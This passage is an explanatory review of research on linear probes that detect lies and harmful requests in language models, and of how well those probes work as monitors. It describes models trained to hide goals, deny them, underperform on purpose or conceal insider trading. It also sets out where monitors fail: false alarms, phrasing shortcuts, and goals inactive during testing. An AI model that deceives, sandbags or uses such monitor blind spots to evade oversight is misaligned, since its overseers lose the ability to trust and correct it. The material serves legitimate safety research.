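This stops working if we add a third kind, such as stalking, at (−2, −2). The three harmful points then average to (0, 0), where the harmless requests are. A linear probe's score for an average of points is the average of their scores, so the three harmful scores average to the harmless score and cannot all be above it. Therefore, no linear probe can separate all three from the harmless requests. A flat boundary can separate two finite groups of points exactly when no weighted average of points in one group is also a weighted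 average of points in the other.

A constant offset doesn't guarantee a boundary between harmful and harmless requests either. If two harmless requests are at 2 and 4 on a number line and their harmful counterparts are at 3 and 5, the offset is 1 for both pairs. But no threshold separates the two groups, because the harmful request at 3 lies between the two harmless ones.

Even when a boundary exists, training may not find it. If we leave out stalking and move malware to (−1, 2), weights of (1, 1) still separate both harms from harmless requests, scoring fraud 2 and malware 1. But a probe trained only on fraud and harmless requests would have weights (1, 0), which give malware a score of −1, below the harmless requests. So a probe can do worse than chance on a new kind of harm even though another probe would catch both kinds. Some boundary nearly always exists in thousands of dimensions,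 so the practical question is which one the probe learns from its training data.

### Detecting a mismatch

Deception depends on a difference between what a model represents as true and what it writes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false, even if they are actually true. The paper counts a belief as established if the model's context clearly supports it, if the model reliably gives it as an answer when nothing pushes the model to lie, or if training instilled it.

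A linear probe cannot catch every mismatch between a belief and a statement by combining those two features, for the same reason that it cannot combine polarity and fact into truth, but it can catch one kind of mismatch. Suppose the first number of an activation is 1 if the model can answer a question and −1 if it can't, and the second is 1 if the model outputs "I know" and −1 if it outputs "I don't know". Weights of (1, −1) give false denials a score of 2, honest replies 0 and false claims of knowledge −2. A threshold of 1 catches every false denial but misses the false claims of knowledge, which score even lower than honest replies. A linear probe can catch both only if the model has already computed whether the two numbers match and represents the result along a separate direction.

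Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, built a detector much like this one. In one of their test sets, models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. With Llama 3.3 70B, 78 of these lies and 112 honest replies consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." To find a direction for knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues put the same scripted denials after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then took the average difference in activations between the two sets. This direction separated the lies from identical honest denials in two of four models, narrowly in a third and not in the fourth. A text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect their topics.

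The detector's other direction came from role-play as deceptive and honest characters. On these lies, its score mostly tracked the wording of the reply. The sum of the two directions ranked lies better than an ordinary trained probe at the same depth in all four models, but both were near chance in one of them.

Another approach makes the model do the comparison. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in first "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and use the difference between the probe's two scores. In one test, two fine-tuned models both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them had it. A probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUC of 0.995 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). That probe was a small transformer rather than a linear classifier.

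A probe of this kind can only be as accurate as the model's own beliefs. For a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, the probe's AUC was only 0.63. Further tests suggested that the model didn't believe it had this goal. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the model's context included an example of the behaviour.

### Learning from instructions to lie

Much of the work on deception probes builds on one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method:

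1. Tell the model to pretend to be an honest person, or a deceptive one.
2. Put the same factual statement after both instructions, as if the model had written it.
3. Collect the activations for each token of the statement except the last five, so that the probe cannot use whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Train a linear probe to tell which instruction came first.

A probe trained on simple facts had an AUC above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed. However, it also flagged fiction, role-play and some completely honest replies.

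Natarajan and colleagues tried to improve deception probes by changing the instructions. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and general variations on "be honest" and "be deceptive". They tested the resulting probes on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets.

| Instruction pair | Average AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.689 | – |
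| One pair for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type of deception for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

For the last row, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the scores, so some of the gain must be luck. Luck doesn't explain all of it, because when they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for each type, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the top three in only 8. The types also overlap, as probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other types gave similar scores to the same replies.

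Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the layer, the training facts and the choice of tokens explained less than 3% each. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But the honest and deceptive training examples differ only in the instruction, so the choice of instruction pair would matter just as much if the probes were detecting some other effect of the instruction.

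### Deception without an instruction

A deployed model that deceives usually does so without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared this spontaneous deception with instructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. The cosine similarity between the directions for the two settings was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. The directions therefore share a component but are far from identical.

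The table shows how well linear probes transferred, with honest and deceptive replies counting equally.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89% |

Transfer was much worse when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

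Detection and steering worked best at different tokens. At the last token of the prompt, a probe for spontaneous deception was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet the average differences in activations at that token made the best steering vectors. Subtracting the spontaneous omission vector lowered the average omission score from 50 to 14 on a 100-point scale. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were almost at right angles at that token, but each could reduce deception in the other setting.

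One possible reason is that Luikham scaled the vectors to a standard length before adding them. A difference too small to classify individual prompts could still change the output once scaled up, if later layers respond to it. This would fit the distinction between detecting a property and triggering a computation.

### Varied concepts or flawed training data?

Deception probes may transfer badly because different kinds of deception have different representations. They may also fail because they learn something that merely accompanies deception in their training data.

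Natarajan and colleagues' matched probes favour the first explanation. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) also reports large differences between kinds of lie in Mistral Small 24B. At the deeper of two layers, the same linear probe had an AUC of 0.84 when the model lied about itself in a game, 0.56 when it hid a user's gender, 0.31 when it gave wrong answers to hazardous questions and 0.13 when it denied knowing such answers. Probes trained separately on each dataset scored between 0.82 and 1.00, but they used activations from after a follow-up question, so the comparison isn't exact.

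The lowest scores fit the second explanation better. If two kinds of lie had unrelated directions, we would expect an AUC of about 0.5. A score of 0.13 suggests that the probe relies on a property that correlates with lying in the training data but with honesty in the test data. More flexible probes trained on the same data have the same problem, and Moustafa and colleagues' quadratic probe did no better on this dataset.

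von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such properties. They asked models factual questions while the models played characters such as a flat-earther, and compared the false answers with true ones that the same models gave as ordinary assistants. A probe can pass this test by recognizing the prompt, so in a second version they put both answers after the character's prompt. In a third test, the correct answer broke an instruction. The model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]".

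All the probes in the table are linear, and the scores are AUCs for telling true answers from false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | True answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
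| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Same, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its extra training examples include questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so a true answer is no longer always an obedient one. This is the same remedy as adding negated sentences to a truth probe's training data. The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since the training data target that problem, but the probe also had the best score with the characters, which were not in its training data.

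This is strong evidence that training data caused many of the earlier failures, because the type of probe stayed the same. Training data probably isn't the only problem. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the instruction test but had an AUC of 0.17 on the test with characters when both answers followed the same prompt.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, give further evidence that a better boundary is often available. They trained probes on role-play in Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC was 0.71 on reports about insider trading and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance. Restricting the probe to about 15 directions, with its weights still fitted on role-play, raised these scores to 0.93 and 0.83. They chose the directions using labelled examples from the new datasets, so these scores show what is possible rather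 than what a monitor would achieve. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of the role-play examples, the scores were 0.88 and 0.66. However, the best directions differed between datasets, so the first explanation may still be partly right.

More varied training data also helps at large scale. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on up to 153,000 conversations from 28 sources and tested whether the probes could spot agents pursuing a hidden task. Performance was still improving at the largest training set. In most of the larger models, an average of linear probes from several layers came within 0.05 AUC of more complex designs, but in Kimi K3 it scored 0.89 while the best designs scored 0.98.

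Flawed training data explain more of the probes' failures on false statements than varied concepts do. The evidence is weaker for deception by omission, because von Klinski and colleagues tested only false statements, and Hollinsworth and colleagues excluded statements that are misleading but true.

### Do different kinds of harm share a direction?

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to racial hatred, in Llama 3.1 8B. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the probes' weights. But all the probes used ordinary instructions as their harmless examples, so the shared direction could partly reflect how those instructions differ from the harmful ones. The probes were right about 90% of the time on similar prompts, but a combination of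 all 55 was right only 60% to 65% of the time on other datasets, depending on which activations it used.

Closely matched prompts give a cleaner comparison. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts on similar topics, such as a fake invoice scheme and a proper invoice process. For each of 11 categories, they took the average difference and removed the part along a general harm direction.

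They then added what was left to the activations for harmless instructions and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The model answered yes much more often for hate and adult content, but there was little or no effect for several other categories, including malware. The categories ranked similarly in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. So a general harm direction exists, but in some categories it leaves out part of what the model treats as harmful.

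The direction between average activations can also miss information that a linear probe can use. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a Gemma model's activations could identify posts about self-harm even though the signal was spread over many directions.

The most direct test of whether harms share a boundary would be to train a probe on some categories of harm and test it on the rest. The closest evidence comes from tests on new datasets. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes were over 98% accurate on data like their training data but caught at most 43% of harmful requests in two new datasets. When the researchers replaced the harmful content with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, the probes still flagged most of the requests. Rephrasing the harmless versions fixed most of these errors,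 which suggests that the probes had learned to detect the phrasing.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) made the test harder by pairing harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic. Probes from five models had AUCs of at least 0.996 on broad data but only 0.70 to 0.86 on 70 such pairs. The harmful request scored higher than the legitimate one in 83% to 93% of pairs. But with thresholds meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests, the probes also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. As in the number-line example, harmful requests can score higher than their counterparts even when no single threshold separates the two groups.

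Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in the three models where Schwarz tried it. The activations therefore contain the information, and training on the broad data had produced the wrong boundary. Most of the evidence on harm also points to flawed training data, though Park, Jeong and colleagues' results show that the categories do differ.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that asking the model to classify a request makes its activations easier to separate across datasets, even if the labels are meaningless. The paper does not claim that the probe then detects harmfulness itself.

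### Probes as monitors

A probe needs little extra compute because it uses activations the model has already produced. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this saving as central to proposals for detecting misuse, since the alternative is to run another language model on the text.

According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, some production systems already use probes that combine activations from many tokens or several layers. But the most advanced monitoring methods still use a model's text and actions rather than its activations.

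Activations also don't always reveal more than the text. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested harm monitors in 15 models on reworded requests. Linear probes at the last token of the request did about as well as text classifiers trained on the same examples. Monitors applied to the activation just before the reply caught more harmful requests, but much of what they detected was the model's decision to refuse.

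Hollinsworth and colleagues report more encouraging results for deception. Their best probe detected agents' hidden tasks with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions, and it cost much less to run. They recommend such probes for any risky deployment but warn that false alarms may be a problem.

Lies are likely to be rare in ordinary use, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors with thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, and the best result was catching 47% of lies. If a million replies contained 100 lies, a detector with those rates would flag 47 of them, along with about 10,000 honest replies.

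A monitor can also miss a goal that is inactive during the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. Their probe flagged 94% of the false denials when the prompt described the user as a business customer, but only 2% of the same denials when the prompt described a free user. The model may not have represented itself as having the goal when the user was a free user.
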